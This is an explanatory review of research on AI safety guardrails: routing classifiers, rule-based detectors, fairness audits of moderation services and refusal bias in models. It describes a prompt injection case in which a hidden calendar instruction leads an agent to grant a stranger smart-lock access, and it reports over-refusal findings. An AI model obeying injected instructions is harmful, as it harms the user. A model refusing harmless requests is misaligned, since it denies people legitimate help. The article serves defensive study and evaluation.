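Three language models decided 62% of the benchmark's labels by unanimous agreement, although Mo and colleagues call it human-annotated. This sensibly saves the annotators' time for difficult cases, but a mistake all three models share, such as treating a certain kind of medical question as unsafe, could enter the benchmark without anyone reviewing it.

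Of GuardZoo's 16,423 unsafe samples, 35% belong to more than one category, so a guardrail that can name only one category per sample will give an incomplete answer on these. The share would probably be higher with a longer list of categories, because the researchers had already merged some that often occur together, such as hate speech and discrimination.

### RouteGuard: a router and five experts

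Mo and colleagues argue that a single model suffers from task interference, in which learning one task makes the model worse at another because both depend on the same parameters. For example, an agent that deletes a user's e-mails without permission has acted unsafely, but the log of its actions may contain no offensive or dangerous text. A model that learns to flag both such logs and slurs has to fit two very different boundaries between safe and unsafe.

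Their alternative, RouteGuard, divides the 15 categories among five small experts:

- The agent expert covers unsafe behaviour by agents.
- The cyber expert covers cyberattacks, copyright violations and the sensitive information of organisations and governments.
- The harm expert covers physical harm, weapons and drugs, self-harm, mental health crises, and the abuse of animals and children.
- The non-violent expert covers unethical behaviour without violence, such as manipulation.
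- The social expert covers hate speech, controversial politics, misinformation and sexual content.

The researchers trained each expert, a copy of Qwen3Guard with 600 million parameters, to list the violations in its own domain and to answer "none" if there are none, even when the case is unsafe in another domain. For example, the cyber expert should answer "none" to a racist joke.

A router, also trained from Qwen3Guard, reads each case first and writes a list of the domains involved. If it writes an empty list, which the researchers call the null route, no expert runs and the case passes as safe. Otherwise the chosen experts run separately, and the system reports every category that any of them found:

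V(x) = ⋃ Eᵢ(x), for every expert i in R(x)

Here x is the case, R(x) is the router's list, Eᵢ(x) is the set of categories that expert i reports, and V(x) is the final set. If V(x) is empty, the verdict is "safe".

In one of GuardZoo's cases, a user asks an agent to look up a doctor's appointment. The calendar entry contains a hidden instruction to give someone called Amy permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the agent follows it. Two of the three labels GuardZoo gives this case are agent safety, because the agent followed instructions in text that a tool returned, and cyberattack, because Amy gained access without the user's consent. If the experts classify the case correctly, the outcome depends on the router.

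| Router's list | Experts' answers | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, cyber | "Agent safety" and "cyberattack" | Unsafe, with both labels |
| Agent | "Agent safety" | Unsafe, with one label missing |
| Harm | "None" | Safe |
| Empty | No expert runs | Safe |

Missing one of two domains does limited damage if the operator only wants to block the action. It does more if the labels decide what happens next, because the security team would not be told about the lock. Missing both domains lets the case through, and the experts can't correct the mistake. Sending the case to the wrong expert doesn't help either, because that expert has learned to ignore violations outside its domain.

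If the router instead sends a harmless case to an expert, the expert can still output "none". A false positive therefore requires errors by both the router and an expert, while an error by the router alone is enough for a false negative.

The choice of router makes a large difference. Mo and colleagues tried four existing routing methods with the same five experts. The best had a macro category F1 of 59.0, compared with 71.0 for RouteGuard's largest router. (Macro category F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the 15 categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.)

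### How much interference costs

Mo and colleagues also trained single-model guardrails on GuardZoo to test whether specialists do better. They held out two of the nine sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, to test the guardrails on unfamiliar data. The table gives the macro F1 across categories and the F1 for telling unsafe cases from safe ones.

| | Categories, familiar sources | Unsafe or safe, familiar sources | Categories, held-out sources | Unsafe or safe, held-out sources |
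|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 70.54 | 91.26 | 19.23 | 36.94 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 69.66 | 90.88 | 24.52 | 65.64 |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 68.80 | 90.46 | 28.93 | 66.11 |
| RouteGuard-4B | 70.24 | 91.45 | 31.01 | 66.05 |
| RouteGuard-8B | 70.99 | 91.48 | 30.37 | 66.33 |

On familiar sources, the largest RouteGuard, RouteGuard-8B, beat the best single model by only 0.45 points on categories, even though it is the larger system, with an 8-billion-parameter router and five experts of 0.6 billion each. If interference were a serious problem for a single model of this size, five specialists should have produced a bigger improvement.

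The benefit is clearer for the smallest models. RouteGuard-0.6B scored 67.76 on categories, compared with 62.65 for the single Qwen3Guard of the same size. But the single model was slightly better at telling unsafe content from safe content, with an F1 of 89.81 against 88.67. An operator who blocks every kind of harm in the same way would therefore gain nothing from using RouteGuard at this size.

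The gaps are wider on the held-out sources, though their size depends on which model RouteGuard is compared with. RouteGuard-8B beat the single Qwen3Guard-8B by 11 points at identifying categories and 29 at telling unsafe from safe. Both systems come from the same family of models, so this is good evidence that routing helped that family with unfamiliar data. But Llama Guard 3, which uses no routing, almost matched RouteGuard at telling unsafe from safe. RouteGuard led it by about 2 points on macro category F1 and 7 on micro category F1, which pools all the categories and so gives common ones more weight.

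Every system's macro category F1 fell by about 40 points or more. The measure may account for part of this, because ToxicChat and OpenAI's dataset probably contain very few examples of some categories, such as unsafe agents, and a handful of cases can then determine a category's score. But the fall is still far larger than any difference between the designs, so specialisation is at best a partial answer to distribution shift.

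A more direct test of interference compares each expert with a single model of the same size on the expert's own domain. At 600 million parameters, the agent expert scored 94.4 and the single model 80.6. The harm expert led by 5.5 points, the cyber expert by 3.1 and the social expert by 1.7, while the non-violent expert was about a point behind. At 8 billion parameters, the agent expert still led by 10.5 points, but the social expert was 2.4 points behind. Sharing one model therefore seems to lower scores mainly on agent safety. Agent safety cases also come in a different format, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of harm from that of the format.

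Some of RouteGuard's gain may also come simply from having several models. Mo and colleagues trained five experts that each covered all 15 categories and differed only in their random starting point. With a small router, choosing two of these generalists per case scored slightly higher than RouteGuard on macro category F1. RouteGuard's specialists did better with a 4-billion-parameter router, so specialization helps only if the router is good enough to use it.

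### Adding a new kind of harm

Separate experts are easier to update when a new threat appears. Retraining a single model on everything takes a lot of compute, while training it only on the new threat can make it worse at detecting the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. With RouteGuard, developers can train one new expert and update the router, leaving the other experts unchanged.

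Mo and colleagues simulated this by introducing the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. The single models trained on each new domain in turn, and their category scores fell. RouteGuard kept its scores much better.

The comparison gives RouteGuard an advantage, though, because the researchers updated its router with 20% of the data from all the domains, including the old ones, while the single models trained on the new domains in sequence without old data. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this sample, but training on a sample of old examples is also a common way to reduce forgetting in a single model. The result supports adding an expert over retraining without old data, but it doesn't show how adding an expert compares with retraining that includes some.

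### R²-Guard: detectors joined by weighted rules

RouteGuard's experts don't share results, so the system can't combine weak signs of danger from different domains into stronger evidence. *R²-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) proposed combining them. It is an early example of the neural-symbolic guardrails that Dong and colleagues called for in the same year.

Each detector gives a probability that the text belongs to its category, and the system also starts with a probability that the text is unsafe overall. People write two kinds of rules. Direct rules link a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe", and indirect rules link one category to another, as in "instructions for self-harm imply self-harm". Each rule has a weight that sets how strongly it counts.

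The system considers every possible combination of true and false for the categories and the verdict. Kang and Li call each combination a possible world, μ, and give it a score:

F(μ) = Πᵢ [pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ)] × exp(Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ satisfies rule j])

In the first part, pᵢ is the probability for item i, and μᵢ is 1 if the item is true in that world and 0 if it is false. This part measures how well the world fits the detectors. The second part adds up the weights wⱼ of the rules that the world satisfies, so a world that breaks a rule with a weight of 1 scores about 2.7 times lower than it would have otherwise. An "implies" rule is broken only when its first half is true and its second half is false. The final probability is the share of the total score that belongs to the unsafe worlds:

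P(unsafe) = sum of F(μ) over worlds where "unsafe" is true / sum of F(μ) over all worlds

Suppose a user asks which common medicines are dangerous together. The self-harm and drugs detectors each give 0.4, and the starting probability for "unsafe" is also 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, a guardrail that uses only the highest score would pass the request. We then add two rules, "self-harm implies unsafe" and "drugs implies unsafe", each with a weight of 1. This example uses Kang and Li's formula with invented numbers.

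| Categories that are true | Score if unsafe | Score if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.064 | 1.596 |
| Self-harm only | 0.709 | 0.391 |
| Drugs only | 0.709 | 0.391 |
| Both | 0.473 | 0.096 |
| Total | 2.956 | 2.475 |

The world where both categories are true and the request is safe breaks both rules, so its score is very low. The probability of "unsafe" is 2.956/(2.956 + 2.475), or about 0.54, so the guardrail flags the request. Neither category would have been enough alone. If the drugs detector had given 0, for example, the probability would have been about 0.47 and the request would have passed.

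Indirect rules reconcile conflicting detector scores. Instructions for self-harm are a type of self-harm, so if the detector for self-harm instructions gives 0.8 and the one for self-harm in general gives 0.2, at least one is probably wrong. With a weight of 1, the indirect rule by itself raises the general probability from 0.20 to 0.34 and lowers the specific one from 0.80 to 0.66.

The number of worlds doubles with every category, so fifteen categories and a verdict make 65,536. Kang and Li therefore also built a version that groups related categories and handles one group at a time. Three groups of five would need only 192 worlds. In their tests, this version took 6% of the reasoning time and was about as accurate.

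### What the 2024 tests found

Kang and Li compared R²-Guard with a simple ensemble that took the highest score from the same detectors. Across six datasets, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 0.869 for R²-Guard, 0.816 for the ensemble and 0.772 for the original Llama Guard. Because the detectors were the same, the 5-point gain over the ensemble must come from how R²-Guard combined their scores, which took almost no extra time.

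The improvement looks larger on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards). R²-Guard caught 98.7% of harmful prompts altered by several attacks, while the ensemble caught 74.7%. But the test contained only harmful prompts, and both systems used a fixed threshold of 0.5. If every rule has a positive weight and takes one of the two forms above, the formula can't lower the starting probability. Some of the improvement may therefore come from R²-Guard being more likely to flag any prompt, harmful or not, which this test couldn't penalise.

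Kang and Li found that they could learn the weights without real examples, by generating random detector scores and labelling a case unsafe whenever its highest score was above 0.5. This worked about as well as training on real data, but it trains the system to reproduce the ensemble's own rule. The request about medicines, for example, would be labelled safe because neither score reaches 0.5. The simulated labels contained no information about which combinations of harm are dangerous, so R²-Guard must have outperformed the ensemble for some other reason.

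These tests are two years old and compared the method with early classifiers. Its main practical requirement is still that someone has to define the categories and write the rules connecting them, but an operator can then add a category by adding a detector and its rules, without retraining the other detectors.

### Stricter forms of logic

Some later designs use rules without weights. *ConceptGuard* (2025) identifies features in the base model, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. A feature counts as on when its activity exceeds a threshold, and the guardrail blocks a prompt if all the features in at least one listed group are on. Such a rule is easy to read, but two features just below their thresholds have no effect, whereas R²-Guard would have combined them. The method also needs access to the base model's internals.

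Developers can often enforce an agent's rules without relying on uncertain detectors. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that cancels a flight the passenger has already taken, because the rule against this appears only in its prompt. The airline could put the rule in the cancellation tool itself, which would check the flight's status and reject the request, so the agent couldn't break the rule even if it were confused or manipulated.

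One study found that ordinary program code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three benchmarks for specialised agents. Of these, 95% needed only simple checks. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke the enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that an agent learns what went wrong when its call is rejected, so it can try something else.

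This guarantee is much stronger than a classifier's, but it covers fewer kinds of problem. Hotel B could make its refund tool reject any refund over £100 that a manager hasn't approved. No such check can decide whether a message is cruel, and code also couldn't check about a quarter of the requirements in the three benchmarks. Those benchmarks are also unusually favourable to this approach, since Hong and colleagues found that 85% of the 80 agent benchmarks they reviewed didn't state requirements precisely enough to verify.

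### Adding up alarms or weighing requirements

RouteGuard takes the union of its experts' outputs, so no expert can cancel another's false alarm. If the harm expert wrongly flags a nurse's question about an overdose, the question stays flagged regardless of the other four experts' outputs.

Granite Guardian can check for opposite failures. Besides harm, its ready-made criteria include "evasiveness", which IBM's general documentation defines as avoiding a request without giving a sufficient reason. An operator could run both checks on the same reply, but the verdicts would remain separate, and the model has no rule for choosing between a slightly risky answer and a slightly evasive one.

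A single model can also be trained to consider both sides before it decides. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a model to write the best case that a prompt is safe, then the best case that it is unsafe, and then a comparison. Among models with the same training data, it had the highest F1 in five of six tests on unfamiliar datasets. Much of the gain came from a training loss that gave more weight to the verdict than to the reasoning. With an ordinary loss, two-sided reasoning often did worse than no reasoning. The model weighs two readings of a prompt, but two requirements can conflict even when everyone agrees on what the prompt means.

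R²-Guard's formula can represent such a conflict, although the published rules don't use it this way. Suppose an operator adds a detector for legitimate medical work and a rule, with a weight of 1, that medical work implies "not unsafe". If the detector gives the question about medicines a score of 0.9, the probability of "unsafe" falls from 0.54 to 0.34, and the request passes. To set the weights, someone has to judge how much a professional reason should count against signs of danger, and a user could try to exploit that judgement by pretending to be a nurse.

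In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a guardrail with one rule to detect unsafe help and another to detect refusals of harmless requests. After the base model drafts an answer, a language model estimates the probability of statements such as "the request is harmful" and "the answer is a refusal". A logic program then combines these probabilities. For example, if the request is harmful with probability 0.9, the answer is harmful with probability 0.8, and the two are independent, the rule for unsafe help gives a probability of 0.72.

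Safety takes priority, so if any rule for unsafe help scores above 0.5, the system instructs the base model to refuse or rewrite. If none does, a rule for needless refusal can lead the system to instruct the model to answer helpfully. The system uses the highest score on each side rather than the sum, because many weak scores from a long policy would otherwise add up to a strong one.

The test used XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts meant to provoke needless refusals and 200 harmful prompts. Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model, wrote the answers, and another language model graded them.

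| | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 2.0% | 22.0% | 12 |
| Policy in the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% | 15 |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% | 33 |
| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% | 30 |

PL-Guard refused seven times as many harmless prompts as the unprotected model, despite having rules against this. One likely reason is the priority order. Another is that PL-Guard applies the rules only to the first draft, so it can't catch needless refusals introduced in the rewrite. Making the rules more detailed, from four statements to 16, reduced both kinds of error, but expanding them to 24 changed neither.

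Compared with the judge, PL-Guard answered 11 fewer harmful prompts and refused 23 more harmless ones. On this test it is the better choice if one harmful answer is worse than about two needless refusals. But if only 1% of requests were harmful and the error rates stayed the same, PL-Guard would add about 166 needless refusals for each harmful answer it avoided. The real number would probably be lower, because most ordinary requests look less suspicious than XSTest's harmless prompts.

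## Safety filters that treat groups unequally

A guardrail can meet all its safety targets and still block one group's legitimate messages much more often than another's. Suppose an operator wants a filter that blocks at least 90% of harmful messages and no more than 5% of harmless ones. It tests the filter on messages from two groups of users, with these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
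|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages blocked | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Harmful messages blocked | 90 of 100 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| All messages blocked | 110 of 1,100 (10%) | 105 of 1,050 (10%) |
| Share of blocked messages that were harmful | 82% | 43% |

Overall, the filter blocks 90% of the harmful messages and 4% of the harmless ones, so it meets both targets. But it is three times as likely to block a harmless message from group B as one from group A. The operator can't detect this from any single decision, and neither target requires counting the mistakes by group.

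The operator also needs enough messages. With 1,000 from each group, chance alone would almost never produce a gap this large. With 100 from each, the same rates would mean two blocked messages against six, a difference that chance could easily produce. Comparing many groups adds the risk of mistaking chance for unequal treatment, because some group will have the worst rate even if the filter treats them all the same. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10% and 100 cases each. The best and worst groups still differed by 9.2 percentage points on average.

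### Why fairness measures disagree

Whether the filter in the table is fair depends on the measure. The filter satisfies demographic parity, which requires it to block the same share of each group's messages, because it blocks 10% of each. It fails equalised odds, which requires the same recall and the same false positive rate for each group, because its false positive rates are 2% and 6%.

Suppose the developers improve the filter so that it blocks only 20 of group B's harmless messages and still catches 45 harmful ones. It now satisfies equalised odds. But it blocks 65 of group B's 1,050 messages, or 6.2%, compared with 10% for group A, so it no longer satisfies demographic parity. The reason is simple arithmetic:

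share blocked = false positive rate + share harmful × (recall − false positive rate)

If a filter has the same error rates for two groups, but the groups send different shares of harmful messages, it must block different shares of their messages. The only exception is a filter whose recall equals its false positive rate, which means it blocks harmless messages as often as harmful ones.

Comparing error rates usually makes more sense for a safety filter, since even a perfect filter would violate demographic parity here. But measuring error rates requires correct labels, and labels can be biased. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to call such a tweet offensive when the researchers told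 them its likely dialect. A filter that copied biased labels perfectly would have no measured errors for any group, but checking demographic parity could still reveal a gap because it doesn't use labels.

### Audits of moderation services

Companies sell guardrails as online moderation services, which return scores for any text a customer sends. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) audited four of these services: OpenAI's, Clarifai's, Google Cloud's and Perspective, which also belongs to Google. They tested the services on public comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, which are labelled with the gender, ethnicity, disability or sexual orientation they mention. The groups in this dataset are therefore the people a comment is about, who may not be the people who wrote it. Achara and Chhabra also collected 1,147 political comments from left-leaning and right-leaning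 forums on Reddit.

For each attribute, they compared comments about one majority group, such as heterosexual people, with comments about all the other groups combined. Their main measure was the demographic parity gap:

gap = |share of minority-group comments flagged − share of majority-group comments flagged|

They also calculated the gap only among comments that a separate classifier rated as negative about the group. This measure, conditional statistical parity, partly allows for the possibility that one group attracts more hostile comments.

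All four services had their largest gaps on sexual orientation, and OpenAI's gaps were larger overall than those of the other three. The researchers also measured OpenAI's gaps on comments that mentioned gender together with another attribute.

| Attribute | OpenAI's gap, attribute alone | OpenAI's gap, combined with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 0.132 | 0.171 |
| Gender | 0.074 | – |
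| Ethnicity | 0.051 | 0.104 |
| Disability | 0.033 | 0.065 |

A gap of 0.132 means that the shares of comments flagged differed by 13.2 percentage points. The gaps for ethnicity and disability roughly doubled in the combined comments, while the gap for gender shrank, so auditing one attribute at a time can miss much of the gap. The measure has no sign, so it doesn't show which group the service flagged more often. It also doesn't show how much of the gap was error, because the dataset's comments about gay people may actually be toxic more often.

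Google Cloud's service had the smallest gaps between groups, close to those of a program that labelled comments at random. Achara and Chhabra included that program as a perfectly fair baseline, but it also shows a weakness of the measure, since random labels are fair only in being equally useless for everyone. Google's service also flagged far more comments than the others. When the researchers raised the threshold for flagging a comment from 0.5 to 0.7, Google's gaps grew, while Perspective's shrank.

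Google's service looks much worse when measured by error rates. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five services with more than five million queries. One test used 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them toxic. Google's service flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Its false positive rate reached 99% in the worst case. The two audits used different data, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but if a service flags nearly everything, the share it flags can't differ much between groups.

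Other services mostly failed by missing harmful text. On ToxiGen, a dataset of partly machine-written statements in which the hateful ones contain no slurs, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements but missed 75.4% of the toxic ones. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services tended to flag too much harmless text about Black and LGBTQ+ people, and that most of them often missed hate aimed at disabled people. The tests date from 2024, and the companies may have changed the services since.

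### Filters that react to dialect and language

A filter can also treat people unequally because of how they write. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested filters that screen requests to image generators. It used a language model to rewrite each of 4,616 standard American English prompts in five other varieties of English. The table compares NSFW-T, a small open-source filter, with OpenAI's moderation service.

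| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts flagged by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

NSFW-T flagged almost three times as many harmless prompts in Chicano English as in standard English. OpenAI's service had almost no false positives in any variety, but it caught slightly less harm in most dialects. One filter can therefore block speakers of a dialect too often while another protects them too little.

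Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the result. The researchers added random typos to the standard prompts until, by a text-encoding model's measure, they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point. However, no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts, so the exact rates may not apply to real users.

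Measuring only false positives can make the group a filter serves worst appear to be the best treated. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages on hateful statements without slurs and on harmless statements that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote a slur to condemn it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless statements in Hindi written in Latin letters, its lowest rate in any language, compared with 26.2% in English. The Hindi rate was low because the filter flagged few Hindi statements of any kind. It missed 77.1% of the hateful ones, compared with 8.6% in English.

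A better model can widen such a gap. Sabadin and colleagues measured how well each system ranked hateful statements above harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving from the smallest Qwen3Guard to the 8-billion-parameter version raised the average score in nine languages from 0.65 to 0.81. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. An operator who checked only the average would conclude that the upgrade had helped everyone. (These guardrails judge requests to chatbots and were not built to moderate hate speech, so the test was harder than their usual work. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds safety systems.)

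### Unequal refusals by the base model

Replacing a biased filter won't help if the base model itself refuses requests unequally. These refusals come from the model's training, and researchers measure them by reading its answers.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024, to write toxic text about different groups. They wrote 800 templates, such as a request for a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve education, and filled each template with each of 41 groups in turn, which gave 32,800 prompts. Prompts from the same template differed only in the group they targeted.

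The models should have refused every prompt, so a lower refusal rate for a group means weaker protection. One model declined to write stereotypes about Mexican people but listed some about French people. On average across the models, refusals were most common for Mexicans, transgender people and Jews, and least common for Americans, Canadians, the French, men, women and Taoists. Refusal rates differed significantly within every attribute except gender in GPT-4o. Prompts that combined an often-refused group with a rarely refused one usually had refusal rates close to those of the often-refused group.

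The refusals that Khorramrouz and Levy call guardrails seem to come mainly from the models themselves. Turning on Gemini's adjustable safety filter, at the setting that blocks only high-risk content, made no significant difference. The models classified their own less obvious answers, and they were poor at distinguishing full compliance from compliance with a disclaimer. They identified outright refusals reliably, so the refusal rates are the study's most trustworthy results.

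When a test mixes toxic and harmless prompts, comparing raw refusal rates between groups can be misleading. Suppose a model refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about group A are toxic, the model refuses 58% of all prompts about that group. If 40% of the prompts about group B are toxic, it refuses 42%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the different shares of toxic prompts in the test.

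In May 2026, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, corrected for this in an audit of 21 open models. They calculated what each group's refusal rate would be if its prompts had the same mix as the whole benchmark:

adjusted rate = refusal rate on harmless prompts × overall share harmless + refusal rate on toxic prompts × overall share toxic

If half of all the prompts in the example are toxic, the adjusted rate is 50% for both groups. The researchers also report the raw rate minus the adjusted rate, which is +8 points for group A and −8 for group B. This difference measures only how much the mix of prompts distorted the raw rate, although the researchers describe a positive value as over-protection. Comparing how a model treats two groups requires either their adjusted rates or separate rates for harmless and toxic prompts.

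The correction made little difference on ToxiGen, the main test of group differences, probably because the ratio of toxic to harmless prompts is nearly the same for every group in that dataset. The largest change in the published results for individual groups was 1.16 points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. The correction could matter much more in a dataset where the ratio varies between groups.

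Some models refused harmless prompts about certain groups more often than other harmless prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of ToxiGen's harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. The older Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a message from someone who said they were proud to be Jewish.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well against toxic prompts. The evidence is weak because it comes mostly from one model, Airavata, which produced harmful answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about mental disability and 2.6% of those about Asian people. DeepSeek-R1-7B, by contrast, had its lowest rate on mental disability. For most models, all these rates were below 1% and depended more on which model judged the answers than on which group the prompt was about. Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate was 0.11% with one judge and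 1.12% with another. The two judges agreed closely on refusals of harmless prompts, so those results are more reliable.

The user's own identity can also affect refusals. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (April 2026), Haq and Saldías asked two models to complete sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. In some prompts, the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish (Singaporean English). The sentence to complete was always in standard English.

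One of the models, Qwen-3-VL-8B, never refused. The other, Gemma-3-12B, was 7.5 points more likely to refuse when the user said he was Black than when he said he was White in an otherwise identical prompt. Saying he was Singaporean lowered refusals by 1.8 points. Refusals almost disappeared with the dialect instructions.

Dialect may explain less of that drop than the researchers suggest. About 98% of the refusals were "soft", such as asking for the full prompt. Out of about 2,200 responses in each condition, Gemma gave 630 soft refusals when the user said he was Black, 116 when he wrote in African American English and 16 when he wrote in Singlish. But it gave only 95 when he used standard English and stated no identity. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from leaving out the user's identity, and only Singlish led to clearly fewer soft refusals than standard English. The study also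 used just one invented instruction for each dialect. Its stronger finding is that a single word about the user's race changed how often the model complied.

### What corrections cost

The most direct way to fix the filter in the first example is to use a separate threshold for each group. The operator could raise the threshold for group B until the filter blocks only 20 of its harmless messages, but the filter might then catch only 38 of group B's harmful messages instead of 45. If members of group B mostly write to each other, they would receive most of the extra harmful messages. Lowering group A's threshold would also close the gap, but it would block 40 more harmless messages.

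Separate thresholds also require the operator to know each sender's group while the filter is running. Two people could then get different verdicts on the same message because they belong to different groups, which many people would consider unfair in itself.

Rebalancing the training data avoids both problems, because the finished filter applies one rule to everyone. Kim and colleagues tested this by retraining the type of model behind NSFW-T on different mixtures of standard English and the five dialects, keeping the total amount of data the same. The table shows the average gap in false positive rates between the dialects and standard English, and the lowest accuracy for any group.

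| Training data | Gap in false positives (points) | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English only | 11.47 | 68.2% |
| 99.5% standard English | 5.24 | 84.6% |
| 99.5% standard English, balanced sampling | 3.00 | 90.8% |
| 99% standard English | 0.12 | 99.5% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | 0.00 | 99.95% |

Balanced sampling keeps the same data but draws equally from every variety at each training step, so the model sees the rare dialect examples more often. A more complicated method that also focused training on the worst-performing group cut the gap only slightly further, to 2.93 points. None of these changes reduced average accuracy.

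The improvement from 5.24 to 3.00 is uncertain because results varied widely over ten training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points before the correction and 5.6 after. Raising the dialects' share of the data from 0.5% to 1% almost removed the gap, which is a more useful finding. Closing the gap would probably be harder elsewhere, because the harmless prompts came from photo captions and the harmful ones from a separate safety benchmark, which may have made them unusually easy to tell apart. An operator would also have to collect and label real dialect examples, which are scarce.

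Paired examples are a good way to correct filters that react to the mention of a group. Developers copy a text, change only the identity in it and give both versions the same label. In *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024) used such pairs to correct three existing classifiers without retraining them. They trained a small model to combine the classifiers' scores into a new verdict, measured which groups the small model treated worst, and retrained it on paired examples with extra weight on those groups.

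They measured fairness by the variance of the scores within each set of paired texts, averaged over all the sets. One harmless request, for a funny meme celebrating a religious culture, originally had a hate score of 0.39 with the word "Jewish" and 0.02 with "Catholic". Each score is 0.185 from their mean, so the variance is 0.185², or about 0.034. After the correction, the scores were 0.01 and 0.00, and the variance was almost zero.

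Across the whole test, average variance fell by 66.2% for hate and 61.9% for violence. Performance on the original test set, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, fell by 1.8% for hate and 0.1% for violence. On a test set with balanced identities, performance rose by more than 10% for both. Both measures are needed because a filter could also reduce variance by giving every text the same score, which would ruin its performance.

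Changing the identity named in a prompt sometimes changes the prompt's meaning, so the pairs need checking. Sturman and colleagues note that asking for a cool LGBTQ+ bar is harmless, while asking for a "straight bar" could imply that gay people are unwelcome. They used a language model and manual review to find such cases, and removed 43 of about 16,000 prompts.

Testing a filter with paired examples requires labels for the groups that a text mentions, but no information about users. Checking whether real users get equal treatment is harder, because the operator must know which group each user belongs to. The operator could guess from names or writing style, but that would create a record of users' ethnicity or religion, which they never chose to share. Wrong guesses would also distort the results. Suppose a filter blocks 2% of one group's harmless messages and 6% of another's, and both groups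 send the same number of harmless messages. If 80% of the guesses are right for each group, and wrong guesses are unrelated to blocking, the measured rates would be 2.8% and 5.2%, and the gap would shrink from 4 points to 2.4. If the guesses rely on the same features of dialect that trigger the filter, they could exaggerate the gap instead.

An operator can avoid guessing users' groups by asking volunteers to state their group and contribute messages for testing. Sabadin and colleagues estimate that, if the normal error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per group give an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800. Each group needs that many harmless messages and that many harmful ones, so detecting the smaller difference in a test of ten groups would take about 16,000 labelled messages.

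## Safety, fairness and privacy measured together in 121 models

The studies so far mostly measured one requirement at a time, so they can't show whether systems that do well on one also do well on the others. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) measured safety, fairness and privacy in the same 121 language models, in more than 5,000 test runs.

Their 46 tests fall into nine groups. Five matter most here: safety alignment (refusing harmful requests and avoiding toxic text), jailbreak robustness, over-refusal, fairness and privacy. The others cover made-up facts, insecure computer code, deliberately altered text and unusual writing styles. All the tests are in English.

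The researchers left the providers' content filters on because users encounter the system that way. A refusal therefore counts the same whether it came from a guardrail or from the base model. They ran the open models on their own machines, presumably without a provider's filter, so the comparison mixes systems with and without guardrails.

### Putting unlike scores on one scale

Every score runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better, so a high score for over-refusal means the model answers most harmless requests. For most tests, the score is the percentage of responses that meet a criterion, such as refusing a harmful request. The researchers average the tests in each group, then average the nine groups to get an overall score.

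Some tests don't produce percentages. In one fairness test, the model guesses people's income from a short description, and the researchers measure how strongly its guesses depend on an attribute such as gender. They use Cramér's V, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other:

V = √(χ² / (n × k))

Here χ² measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the attribute made no difference, n is the number of people, and k is one less than the number of attribute values or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. Suppose a model predicts a high income for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Then χ² is 8, n is 200, k is 1, and V is 0.2. The fairness score is 1 − V, or 80 out of 100. With ten times as many people and the same proportions, χ² would be 80 but V would still be 0.2, which is why the researchers prefer V.

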